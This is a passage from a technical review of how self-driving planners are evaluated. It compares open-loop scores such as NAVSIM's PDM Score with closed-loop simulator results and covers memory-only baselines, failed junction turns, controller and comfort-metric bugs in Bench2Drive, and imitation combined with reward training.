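They then looked for types of scene in which cameras made a clear difference and found none. The memory planner scored 2.7 points lower than the camera version in scenes with a vehicle ahead and 0.9 points lower in scenes with cyclists, but 0.8 points higher in the 135 scenes with merging vehicles.

These results show that the PDM Score would barely change if DrivoR ignored traffic when it has cameras, but they don't show that it does. A difference of two or three points between camera planners may come from how well they perceive the road or how closely their training matched the test. Both DrivoR and its memory version learn to predict the parts of the PDM Score. Even without cameras or memories, DrivoR scored 6.5 points more than the simpler network with the same kind of information.

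### Where memory is not enough

Löwens and colleagues repeated the experiment on other benchmarks. The last column of the table shows what share of the gap between the motion-only planner and the camera planner is closed by memories. This share is calculated from their scores, which are on different scales across benchmarks.

| Test | Motion only | With memories | With cameras | Gap closed by memories |
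|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, original test | 72.9 | 91.1 | 93.7 | 88% |
| NAVSIM, hardest test | 28.3 | 45.0 | 46.7 | 91% |
| RealEngine, open loop | 65.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 | All |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 55.1 | 72.3 | 88.2 | 52% |
| RealEngine, added road users | 39.2 | 28.1 | 53.8 | None |
| RealEngine, two copies of the planner | 51.9 | 43.4 | 63.9 | None |
| HUGSIM | 29.1 | 32.2 | 36.4 | 42% |
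| Bench2Drive, Driving Score | 11.6 | 34.7 | 61.0 | 47% |

RealEngine, a simulator that renders realistic images from real recordings, provides the cleanest comparison because its open-loop and basic closed-loop tests use the same 14 NAVSIM scenes, the same short duration and traffic that doesn't react. The memory planner scored slightly higher than the camera planner in open loop but 16 points lower in closed loop. After the first step of a closed-loop test, the car's speed and acceleration result from the planner's own driving, so they no longer indicate what the human driver was reacting to.

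When RealEngine added road users who weren't in the recording, the memory planner did worse than the motion-only planner. It may have driven further into the scene because its memory included the road. The exact scores mean little because there were only 21 of these tests, but a planner that receives no information about an added pedestrian cannot respond to one.

On Bench2Drive, the car starts every route from a standstill, so its initial motion gives no clue. The memory planner completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, against about 67 for the camera version. It succeeded on all five routes where a vehicle cuts in from a motorway ramp, because it had learned to always slow down before the merge. It fell furthest behind the camera version on routes that required seeing the current scene, such as those with pedestrians, sudden obstacles or traffic lights.

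The Bench2Drive comparison is harder to interpret than the others. Löwens and colleagues had to build their own version of DrivoR for it. That version scored 61.0, far below the 85.9 of SimLingo, a strong camera planner. The memory version often stayed parked, so they made it pick the path predicted to make the most progress, which raised its score from 26.6 to 34.7.

HUGSIM, another realistic closed-loop simulator, shows that longer drives alone do not make a test demanding. The memory planner's drives there lasted up to 56 seconds, but the 87 scenarios come from just 12 mostly straight routes, and adding cameras raised the score by only 7.3 points.

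### Had the planner memorised the streets?

NAVSIM's training and test drives cover many of the same streets, so the camera planner might have memorized those streets during training. This could explain the memory result. If so, splitting the data with less overlap between training and test streets would fix the benchmark.

To test this, Löwens and colleagues removed all Pittsburgh drives from the camera planner's training data and then tested it only in Pittsburgh. Its score on NAVSIM's hardest test rose from 39.0 to 42.7. When they did the same with two Bench2Drive towns, the Driving Score barely changed (61.0 before and 61.2 after). Removing relevant training data should not improve a planner, so the rise in Pittsburgh may be due to chance differences between training runs. But neither test showed the large fall that relying on memorised streets would have caused.

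The camera planner can therefore detect the layout of streets that were not in its training data. Testing in a new city would not fix the benchmark, because a planner could still score well there by using the road layout and ignoring the traffic.

### Similar errors, different driving

Before NAVSIM, researchers had already questioned whether open-loop scores predict driving. For *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA while a program controlled the throttle and brake. They varied the networks' size, training data (from 0.2 to 80 hours) and training method. They measured how well each network predicted an expert's steering on recorded drives, then had it drive 25 trips in an unfamiliar town.

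Ignoring its sign, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The calculation left out the half of the networks with the largest errors, which probably lowered the correlation, but benchmarks mostly compare good models anyway.

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every one, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief, large mistake in a bend can cause a crash but hardly changes the average error over hours of driving. In the town used for training, a network trained on 25 hours of data had a larger squared error than one trained on 5 hours, but it completed 76% of its trips, compared with 60%.

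Changing the test data raised the correlation more than changing the formula did. Codevilla and colleagues added images from two cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, which show the road roughly as it looks when the car has turned off course. Adding these images raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.77. This fits the account of distribution shift, because the side images test whether a network can recover from a mistake. With the forward camera alone, the best formula reached 0.65. It ignored small errors and counted only how often the network confused left, right and straight on.

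Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the experiment with 82 variants of TransFuser, an imitation-trained planner, on CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The formula that had reached 0.65 now had a correlation of only 0.22 with the Driving Score. Their own measure, which gives more weight to errors when the model is uncertain, had the highest correlation, at 0.69. The PDM Score's correlation was clearly lower than that. The researchers created some of the variants by randomly switching off parts of the network during the test, so the set is not much like the models on a leaderboard.

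The 2023 nuPlan competition, held between these two studies, scored planners in both open and closed loop. Wang and colleagues report that the entry with the best open-loop score did poorly in closed loop. That same year, in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Daniel Dauner and three co-authors found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving, which they attributed to compounding errors, replayed traffic and distribution shift. Dauner later led the development of NAVSIM, which was meant to come closer to a closed-loop test.

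### Does the PDM Score do better?

Wang and colleagues looked for planners with published results on both recorded scenes and Bench2Drive. For seven planners, they report a Spearman correlation of ρ = −0.36 between displacement error and Driving Score. This correlation compares the planners' rankings instead of their scores. Because lower error is better, ρ would be close to −1 if displacement error reliably predicted Driving Score. A correlation as weak as −0.36 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.43). The scores in their table give −0.14 instead, and leaving out the planner with the largest error changes the figure to +0.37. Seven planners are too few to show much except that the relationship isn't strong.

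The PDM Score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 with the Driving Score across eight planners. Those planners are in the first eight rows of the table. The last three rows show planners for which Löwens and colleagues list scores on both benchmarks.

| Planner | PDM Score | Progress | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
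| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| AutoVLA | 89.1 | 81.9 | 78.8 |
| ReCogDrive | 90.8 | 87.3 | 71.4 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 90.0 | 61.0 |

Three planners (UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt) appear in both of Wang and colleagues' samples. The PDM Score ranks them correctly, while displacement error ranks them in exactly the reverse order. This is a tiny sample, but it is the study's only direct comparison of the two measures.

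A correlation of 0.90 from eight planners is fragile. Adding AutoVLA and ReCogDrive lowers it to 0.78, and adding DrivoR as well lowers it to 0.51. These additions may be unfair, because DrivoR's Driving Score comes from a version that Löwens and colleagues rebuilt, and Wang and colleagues deliberately left out planners whose setup differed between the two benchmarks. But all three are plausible additions, and including them reduces a strong correlation to a moderate one.

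The sample has other weaknesses. It includes only planners whose developers published both scores, or whose scores other papers had collected. Most of the Driving Scores come from single runs, although the same model's score can vary by about 5 points between runs. The planners also differ in their sensors, image networks and training data.

Among the parts of the PDM Score, progress had the highest correlation with the Driving Score (0.83), well above the collision term (0.45). Avoiding collisions still matters, but six of the eight planners score between 98.1 and 98.6 on that term, so it barely separates them. Wang and colleagues also found that multiplying just the collision, road and progress terms gave a correlation of 0.90, the same as the full formula. Adding just the road and progress terms also gave 0.90, so a comparison of eight planners cannot establish which formula is best.

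SafeDrive is the main exception to the pattern. It has the best results in the sample for avoiding collisions, avoiding near misses and staying on the road. It ranks third on the PDM Score but drops to fifth on the Driving Score. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, which they say led to penalties for driving too slowly on Bench2Drive.

Their own data give two reasons to doubt this. First, Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 have higher Driving Scores than SafeDrive but make less progress on NAVSIM. Second, the Driving Scores in this comparison follow Bench2Drive's rules, which leave out the penalty for slow driving. Caution could still have lowered SafeDrive's score if the car got stuck or ran out of time, but the published scores cannot show whether this happened.

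### When only scale changes

Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained 84 models of one design, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable weights, on about 447,000 hours of manual driving. The models received road lines, traffic-light states and the positions of other road users instead of images, and learned to predict how everyone in the scene would move.

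Baniodeh and colleagues then briefly retrained models of different sizes to follow a route and tested them in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users repeated their logged movements, while others were controlled by learned models that could react. Every tenth of a second, the model under test generated 128 plans, and the car followed one close to their average. The researchers adjusted how strongly each model favoured progress until all were about equally assertive.

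As they spent more computation on training, the training loss, the displacement errors and the closed-loop failures all fell. The failures roughly followed the curve

$$\eta(C) = aC^{b} + K$$

where $\eta$ is the number of failed simulations, $C$ is the amount of computation, and $a$, $b$ and $K$ are constants fitted to the results. Because $b$ is negative, failures fall as $C$ grows, but never below $K$.

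Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no such link because they compared planners with different designs, sizes and training objectives. Their own study changed only the scale. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern for behaviour cloning: both open-loop errors and closed-loop results varied with the amount of training data.

However, Baniodeh and colleagues define failure in a way that makes the open-loop and closed-loop measures more likely to agree. They count a simulation as failed if the car causes a collision or makes much more or much less progress than the human driver did. A model can therefore fail by waiting a little longer than the human, even if it stays safe. This means the closed-loop measure partly tests how well the model imitates the driver, as the open-loop measures do. Because the count combines all three kinds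 of failure, it is unclear how much collisions alone fell.

The two kinds of score can also disagree for models that share a design. Aich and colleagues tested 82 variants of TransFuser and found mostly weak correlations between the scores. Li, Liu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in their nuPlan experiments. The Waymo result applies to models that were trained in the same way, tuned to be equally assertive, and differed only in scale.

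### Which comparisons are reasonable?

When a developer trains a larger version of the same planner on more data, a lower open-loop error is a reasonable sign of better driving, provided that occasional closed-loop tests confirm the link. Recorded scenes also let developers find some faults quickly without a simulator, such as a plan that leaves the road or drives into a stationary car. NAVSIM is clearly a good test of whether a planner can read a road layout, because memories of the road raised DrivoR's score so much.

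For planners of different designs, a large gap in scores is more informative than a small one. In Wang and colleagues' sample, all three pairs that change places are within 3 points of each other on the PDM Score. With the three extra planners included, the largest gap between two planners that change places is 5.4 points, between DrivoR and WoTE. A planner that scores 93 is probably better than one that scores 83, but the leading planners are now so close that their order on NAVSIM is weak evidence of their order on the road.

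Recorded scenes provide much weaker evidence about whether a planner reacts to traffic or can recover from its own mistakes. Matching the human score of 94.8 on NAVSIM does not show that a planner drives as well as a person, since a planner that could not see the traffic came within 4 points of that score. Leaderboards could make scores easier to interpret by also listing a memory planner's score. Scoring a memory planner requires repeated drives through the same places with accurate positions, which WOD-E2E does not provide.

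Guan and colleagues recommend that any general claim about a planner be backed by at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. They add that Bench2Drive's results are tied to CARLA's artificial towns, so doing well there does not show that a planner can handle real streets.

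## What does simulated driving add, and how can it mislead?

Closed-loop simulation can show what a planner does after its own mistakes, which recorded scenes cannot. The test also relies on other programs to render what the car observes, convert each plan into steering, throttle and brake commands (the controller), move the other road users and score the drive. A fault in any of them can raise or lower the score, so the score may not reflect how well the planner drives.

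### Building the world

In CARLA, which runs on a game engine, designers assemble a town from 3D models and script events such as a pedestrian stepping out. *Gen-NCAP* notes that designing such scenarios by hand takes a lot of work and that the images don't look quite real.

In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) brought real traffic movements into CARLA, though the images are still computer graphics. They filmed 15 junctions in Beijing for 100 hours from high roadside cameras, which capture road users that a car's own cameras would miss. Software tracked everyone in the video, and the team rebuilt each junction from maps, satellite images and street photographs. In each of 800 clips, the car under test takes the place of one recorded vehicle.

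nuPlan and Waymax leave out images. The planner receives the lanes and the position, size and speed of each road user, which makes a drive cheap to simulate. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021), in *nuPlan*, presented theirs as the first closed-loop benchmark for learned planners. Such a test can show whether a planner yields to a cyclist it knows about, but not whether it would have noticed the cyclist.

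Photorealistic simulators rebuild a street from the log of a real drive. HUGSIM does this with Gaussian splatting, which represents the street as many small, blurry, coloured blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until images rendered from the car's recorded positions match the real photographs. The simulator can then render the street from a new position, such as half a metre further left. The further the simulated car strays from the recorded path, the less information the photographs provide about what its cameras should see.

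The table describes the three photorealistic benchmarks that Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, used for the experiments below.

| | HUGSIM | AlpaSim | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 436 scenarios | 433 clips | 100 city routes |
| Length | Up to 100 s | 20 s | Up to 100 s |
| Source of scenes | Four driving datasets | NVIDIA Physical AI | nuPlan |
| Other traffic | Scripted vehicles in 81% of scenarios | Replays the log | Replays the log (main version) |
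| Known weakness | Some scripted vehicles deliberately hit the car | Replayed vehicles often hit cautious cars from behind | Route points can lie off the lane, and a collision does not end the drive |

*DriveArena* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer type of simulator, in which a generative model produces the camera images for simulated traffic on any street map, without needing a recording of the street.

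### Replayed, rule-driven and learned traffic

A simulator that replays recorded traffic cannot test negotiation. Suppose that in the recording, the human driver merged into a queue because someone slowed down to let them in. If the planner reaches the queue two seconds later, the gap has closed and nobody will open another. Yu and colleagues still chose replay for their junctions, arguing that simulating reactions for so many road users would be slow and that existing reactive models can behave erratically at busy junctions.

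Rule-driven vehicles usually follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. It sets a vehicle's acceleration to

$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + v\tau + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the desired gap. The desired gap depends on a minimum distance $s_0$, a time gap $\tau$ and the closing speed $\Delta v$. The constants $a$ and $b$ are the vehicle's maximum acceleration and comfortable braking rate.

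Suppose the car under test cuts in 8 metres ahead of a simulated vehicle, and both are doing 10 m/s. If the simulated vehicle has a desired speed of 15 m/s, a minimum distance of 2 metres and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, its desired gap is 17 metres. With $a$ at 1 m/s², it immediately brakes at 3.7 m/s². A human driver might take a second to react, or might be looking at a phone. Rule-driven traffic can therefore make cutting in look safer than it is, and it cannot test how a planner handles other drivers' mistakes.

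Learned traffic models imitate the road users in logs, so they can produce hesitation, late braking and other behaviour that the formula leaves out. However, like a planner trained by imitation, and for the same reasons, they can drift into situations their training data did not cover. If a learned vehicle then hits the car under test, it may be unclear which model drove badly.

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Montali, Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures how realistic simulated traffic is. Each entrant's model receives a map and about one second of recorded movement, and must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, each covering every road user in the scene. The scorer compares the simulated movements with the real ones on features such as speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest road user, collisions and distance to the road edge.

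If 24 of the 32 versions put a car's speed in the same narrow band as its real speed, the scorer estimates that the model gave the real outcome a probability of about 0.75. If only one version does, the estimate is about 0.03. The scorer combines these probabilities across features into a single realism score, with extra weight on collisions and leaving the road. The traffic model with the best score is the one that drives most like people, which is not necessarily the most careful one.

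However, the challenge can only compare simulated traffic with what happened in the log. If a planner stops in the middle of a junction where the recorded driver went through, there is no recording of how other drivers would have responded. A high realism score therefore doesn't show whether a traffic model reacts properly to a badly driven car, which is when its reactions matter most.

### Six planners and 269 turns

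The largest of the recent closed-loop experiments tested planners on a simple task, turning at a junction. Gao and colleagues collected all 269 roughly right-angled turns in HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey that the recorded human driver had made and that they could score in full. They ran six published planners and one of their own, and scored each turn from 20 metres before the junction to 5 metres after it.

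A planner failed if it left the road, caused a collision, missed the turn, stalled or never reached the junction. Crossing a lane marking and running a red light did not count as failures. If another vehicle caused a collision, the researchers left that turn out of the count.

The table gives the percentage of turns passed. Bold marks a planner's home benchmark, the one its developers trained on or reported results for. "Garage" is a planner in the style of TransFuser, and Alpamayo 1.5 is an NVIDIA model that writes a sentence of reasoning before each plan.

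| Planner | PDM Score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13 | 38 | **54** |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | **68** |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | **66** | 28 | 42 |
| Garage | 88.6 | **54** | 41 | 51 |
| Gao and colleagues' policy | 88.5 | **76** | 56 | 47 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

The same planners succeeded at turns more often on NAVSIM than in closed-loop simulation. Gao and colleagues selected 2,406 NAVSIM scenes in which the human driver turned by at least 30° within four seconds. A plan succeeded if it turned at least half as far as the driver and passed the checks for collisions, road limits, driving direction and traffic lights. AutoVLA, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage succeeded in 86–95% of these scenes, but passed 9–68% of the closed-loop turns, depending on the planner and simulator.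 The closed-loop rule was more lenient, since it allowed red-light violations.

About half of the NAVSIM scenes begin with the car already turning, so a planner only has to continue the turn. A planner that misses the turn may also lose little of its score, because a car heading straight is often still on the road four seconds later. In one scene, the human driver turned 50° to the right, and a plan that went almost straight still scored 0.95.

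Part of the closed-loop gap may come from how the researchers had to connect planners to unfamiliar simulators. They gave each planner inputs close to those in its training data, but some camera views on AlpaSim and Odyssey were partly black. The worst case was UniAD, which was missing up to 62% of a rear view on Odyssey. UniAD and AutoVLA also failed on at least a third of the straight stretches there, so difficulty with turns doesn't fully explain their low scores. DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage completed 87–91% of the straight stretches, so their results are better evidence of a specific difficulty with turns.

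The five planners developed on one of the three benchmarks passed 64% of turns on that benchmark and 36% on the other two. The difference was largest on AlpaSim, where the three planners developed on it passed 54–76% and the others at most 19%. The advantage was less clear for planners developed on HUGSIM, since UniAD did slightly better there than DrivoR. A developer can gain this kind of advantage without training on the test scenes, by choosing the version of a planner that scores best on them.

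### Where the turns went wrong

On each simulator, leaving the road accounted for 38–48% of the six published planners' failures, while collisions with other vehicles accounted for about a tenth.

Gao and colleagues ran planners through each HUGSIM turn from eight starts to find out when a turn goes wrong. One start was 25 metres before the junction and another was 40 metres before it. The other six varied the 25-metre start by moving the car half a metre to either side, angling it 3° to either side, or making it 1 m/s faster or slower. Most planners passed from some starts and failed from others on 23–41% of the turns, and AutoVLA did so on 69%.

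The planners corrected most of these differences on the approach, and the changes in heading and speed had disappeared by ten metres before the junction. The researchers then paired passing and failing drives of the same turn. Before the junction, the failing car's heading was further from the human driver's than the passing car's was in about half of the pairs, as expected by chance. Five metres into the junction, it was further in 82% of the pairs.

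One experiment tested how much the car's heading matters by rotating the car at the junction entrance on turns that a planner normally passed. The table shows how many of these turns the planner then failed.

| Change at the entrance | Garage | Gao and colleagues' policy | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated 4° towards the inside of the turn | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |
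| Moved 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |

A rotation in the wrong direction therefore caused roughly a fifth to a third of the turns to fail. The 5-centimetre shift is a weak comparison, because a car pointing 4° off course moves about 70 centimetres sideways over 10 metres. The experiment shows that a small heading error can make a turn fail, but not that heading matters more than position.

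The reverse experiment is more convincing. On turns that had failed, the researchers rotated each plan to cancel the car's heading error relative to the human driver's path. The typical correction was 0.7° on AlpaSim and 1.8° on Odyssey. With these corrections, 36 of the 71 failed turns succeeded, compared with only three when corrections of the same size were made in a random direction. A planner could not make these corrections itself, because it does not have the human driver's path, but the result shows that many of the failed turns were close to succeeding.

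### What this adds to compounding error

Some of Gao and colleagues' results fit the usual account that a policy drives worse once its own errors have taken it off the human driver's path. Inside junctions on AlpaSim, garage's plans went wrong 2–3% of the time from the human driver's positions and 12% of the time from positions it had reached by its own driving.

But the errors did not grow steadily with distance. They shrank on the approach, and most planners also recovered from drifting on straight roads. The planners could fail without straying far from familiar positions. In failed turns, the first bad plan typically came when the car was 0.2–0.5 metres from the human path, whereas cars that completed their turns were typically more than 0.8 metres from it.

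Where an error happens seems to matter more. In DAgger's theory, a wrong action does less harm if the expert could easily recover from it. An error of a few degrees does little harm on a straight road because the car has time to correct it before leaving the lane. In a junction, the car has to judge a changing heading within a few metres, and several of these planners corrected too little. An average error rate for a whole drive would not show this difference.

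Missed turns, where the car drove straight on, had another cause and made up about two thirds of WA-JEPA's failed HUGSIM drives and half of DrivoR's. Reversing the navigation command from left to right at a T-junction changed the direction of WA-JEPA's plan by less than 1°. In 78% of the turns in its NAVSIM training data, the car's recent motion already showed that it was turning, so the planner could learn to predict most turns without using the command.

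DrivoR followed the command mainly at low speed, probably because human drivers in the logs had already slowed down for their turns. On 110 missed turns, the researchers gave DrivoR a false speed reading of 2 m/s when the car was going faster. It then turned on 63 of them and passed 33. This is another case of a policy learning the wrong cue, and the planner's high NAVSIM score did not reveal it.

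### Training a policy to turn

Gao and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. They started with the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system not designed for turns at junctions. They left the model's image network unchanged and trained the remaining 5% of its parameters in two stages.

The first stage used driving logs and raised the AlpaSim pass rate from 19% to 51%. In the second stage, the policy drove in AlpaSim, and a program with access to the map labelled each position with a path back to the lane. This is closed-loop DAgger with that program as the expert, and it raised the pass rate to 76%. Over both stages, the pass rate also rose from 11% to 56% on Odyssey and from 3% to 47% on HUGSIM.

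Ordinary log training therefore produced more than half of the gain on AlpaSim. To measure what DAgger contributed, the researchers repeated the training without the positions the policy had reached by itself. The pass rate fell by 9 percentage points on AlpaSim and by 14 and 15 points on the other two simulators, where the policy had not practised.

An obvious next step is to push the car off course at junctions and train it to return, as ChauffeurNet did with altered recordings. After this training, the policy recovered from 23 of 27 artificial pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained for equally long without them. But it got no better at turns when it wasn't pushed, on any simulator, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower. It had learned to steer back by relying on the route it was given, which can be several metres off the lane on Odyssey.

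When the researchers also made the route unreliable during training, the policy seemed to improve by 8 or 9 points on Odyssey. But a control run that trained for just as long on the old data improved by 5 points, and the new data had no clear benefit over it. Without that control, the change would have looked like a successful remedy.

### When the test software steers

The controller between a planner and the simulated car can hide poor driving. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in Bench2Drive. The benchmark's default controller calculates one steering angle towards a point on the planner's path and another towards the next point on the official route. It uses the route's angle if that is smaller or if the car is far off course. In some scenarios, the controller replaced the planner's steering in more than half of all frames.

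The researchers switched this off and tested UniAD and VAD, an early camera planner, on ten Bench2Drive routes. As a second correction, they moved the route points closer, because UniAD had learned from points about 5 metres ahead and the benchmark typically supplied points 65 metres ahead. The table shows the Driving Scores.

| Planner | Default software | Planner does its own steering | Route points also corrected |
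|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | – | – |

On these routes, most of UniAD's score came from the benchmark's software. The last row shows a car that drives at 5 m/s towards the next route point and never brakes, yet came within 5 points of both planners.

Testing on only ten routes can exaggerate such effects, because a single failed route can change the average by up to 10 points. On all 220 routes, UniAD's score fell much less, from a published 45.8 to 37.6 with both corrections. The fault also affects only planners that use the default controller, as two of the eight in the study did.

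Bench2Drive's comfort measure splits a drive into one-second pieces and reports the share in which acceleration, jerk and turning stay within limits. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found several programming errors in it. One compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too high. Almost any moving car failed, while a stationary car passed in every piece. Across eight planners, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent standing still. UniAD and VAD, which stood still for almost half of the time, had the two highest comfort scores.

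Correcting the programming errors reduced the correlation to 0.66. The researchers then divided each route into 100 segments of equal distance instead of into seconds, which reduced it to 0.06. They note that the change was designed to lower the correlation, so the drop does not prove that the new measure captures comfort. Faster planners did tend to score lower on it, as one would expect. The old measure also made good driving look uncomfortable, but with the new one that relationship disappeared once the researchers allowed for speed.

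### A human driver who cannot react

Recorded human drives provide a useful check on HUGSIM. They score 0.88 out of 1 in scenarios without added vehicles and 0.15 in scenarios with them. Because 81% of scenarios add vehicles, the recorded drives average about 0.29 overall, below the leading planners' 0.46.

The recording repeats the driver's path and speed whatever happens, so it drives into vehicles that were never on the real street. A person at the wheel would brake for many of them, so the result does not mean that the planners drive better than people. It does show that HUGSIM's score depends mostly on reactions to scripted traffic, some of which attacks the car. WA-JEPA and garage have the same overall score, although WA-JEPA passes 68% of turns and garage 51%.

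Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PlanWAM*, report a planner that scores 93.8 on NAVSIM and 38.7 out of 100 on HUGSIM. The scores for recorded human drives fall even further, from about 95 to about 29, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the planner. According to Aghajanzadeh and colleagues, HUGSIM also grades the path a planner predicts, which may differ from the path the car drives.

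### Safety-critical events

Other benchmarks concentrate on dangerous situations. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, 2024) based its scenarios on European crash tests, staging collisions with stopped, oncoming and crossing vehicles. Gao and colleagues report that two early planners, UniAD and VAD, crashed in 89% and 93% of these runs respectively.

*NavSafe-∞* (Bao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) is a larger comparison, covering 28 kinds of event in 280 scenarios derived from real driving logs. The best of 20 learned policies handled 62% of the events, while a planner with hand-written rules handled 81%. Higher open-loop scores did not reliably correspond to better results.

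This is strong evidence against assuming that learned planners now outperform rule-based planners in emergencies, but weaker evidence that rule-based planners would do better on the road. In simulation, rule-based planners usually receive the exact position of every road user, while camera-based planners have to detect road users in images. If that was the case here, part of the 19-point gap comes from perception.

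*AutoAgent0* (2026) gives some idea of how much a planner can gain from outside help. On the same scenarios, the success rate was 51% for DrivoR, 49% for SparseDriveV2 and 30% for AutoVLA. The researchers then added three components: a separate detector, a program that checks each plan against explicit rules, and a language model that chooses a recovery manoeuvre when the program rejects every plan. With these, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose to 64%.

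In another simulator, adding only the rule checks cut collisions from 0.45 to 0.10 per route, but also lowered the success rate slightly, from 63% to 60%. A car that can reject bad plans but has no good alternative often stops.

### Checking a simulated result

Simple baselines are the easiest check on a planner's score. A developer can run a parked car, a constant-speed car and the recorded human drive through the same scoring software. If a car without sensors scores close to the planner, the score is poor evidence that the planner uses its cameras.

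When comparing planners, the number of independent places matters more than the number of drives. HUGSIM's 99 turns, each driven from eight starts, give almost 800 drives but come from only 22 places. On these drives, Gao and colleagues could reliably tell the two planners apart in only 4 of the 21 possible pairs. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway roadworks, sensibly treats two planners as tied when their Driving Scores differed by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

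Developers should also test a planner in a simulator they did not use to train it or to choose between versions. *Lao Siji* (2026) tests another openpilot-based policy this way. Its developers collected practice drives only in AlpaSim, kept HUGSIM, Odyssey and NAVSIM for testing, and disclosed where the training logs overlapped with the tests.

Changing one part of the simulator at a time shows how much a result depends on that part. *ManeuverFlow* (2026) runs the same 288 high-risk scenarios with replayed and with rule-driven traffic. When Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's controller with one similar to AlpaSim's, their policy completed only 6 of 12 turns it had previously driven cleanly, so its pass rate depends on the controller as well as the policy.

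Total scores from closed-loop simulation, such as the PDM Score, need separate figures for each component. In *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026), a new method of choosing between plans improved Alpamayo 1.5's average score in AlpaSim, but collisions rose slightly. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) warns that any term for matching the human driver's path rewards imitation, even in closed-loop simulation.

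Finally, developers can compare a planner's output on real and rendered images of the same place. Gao and colleagues tested the planner garage this way at 14 turns and found that its plans were rarely wrong on either kind of image. But the check works only along the recorded path, where real photographs exist.

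## Can rewards correct what imitation gets wrong?

Developers can train a planner in the same simulator that they use to test it, if they supply a reward. The planner can then practise recovering from its own mistakes, something human driving logs rarely show. But developers then have to define good driving, which imitation let them avoid. They have tried adding a very simple reward to imitation, writing a fuller reward and dropping the human data, inferring a reward from people, and using a benchmark's score as the reward.

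### Imitation plus a simple reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, describe BC-SAC, a Waymo method that trains one policy on human logs and a reward together. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is the discounted return when the policy $\pi$ drives in simulation. The second grows as the policy gives a higher probability to the actions $a$ that human drivers took in the recorded situations $D$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much imitation counts. The policy learns from both terms in situations the logs cover, and mainly from the reward elsewhere.

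The reward has two parts. The car loses points when it comes within 1 metre of another vehicle, up to 1 point per step on contact. It also loses points when it is less than 1 metre inside the edge of the road, up to 2 points per step once it is 1 metre beyond the edge.

The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A separate network estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss, and the policies in the table were trained on the tenth with the highest estimated risk. A failure means the car hit something or left the road. Other road users repeated their recorded movements.

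| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation (MGAIL) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only (SAC) | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods, and 55% less often than behaviour cloning. Across all scenes, it did no better than MGAIL and drove less distance. The reward therefore helped most where human examples were scarce, as intended.

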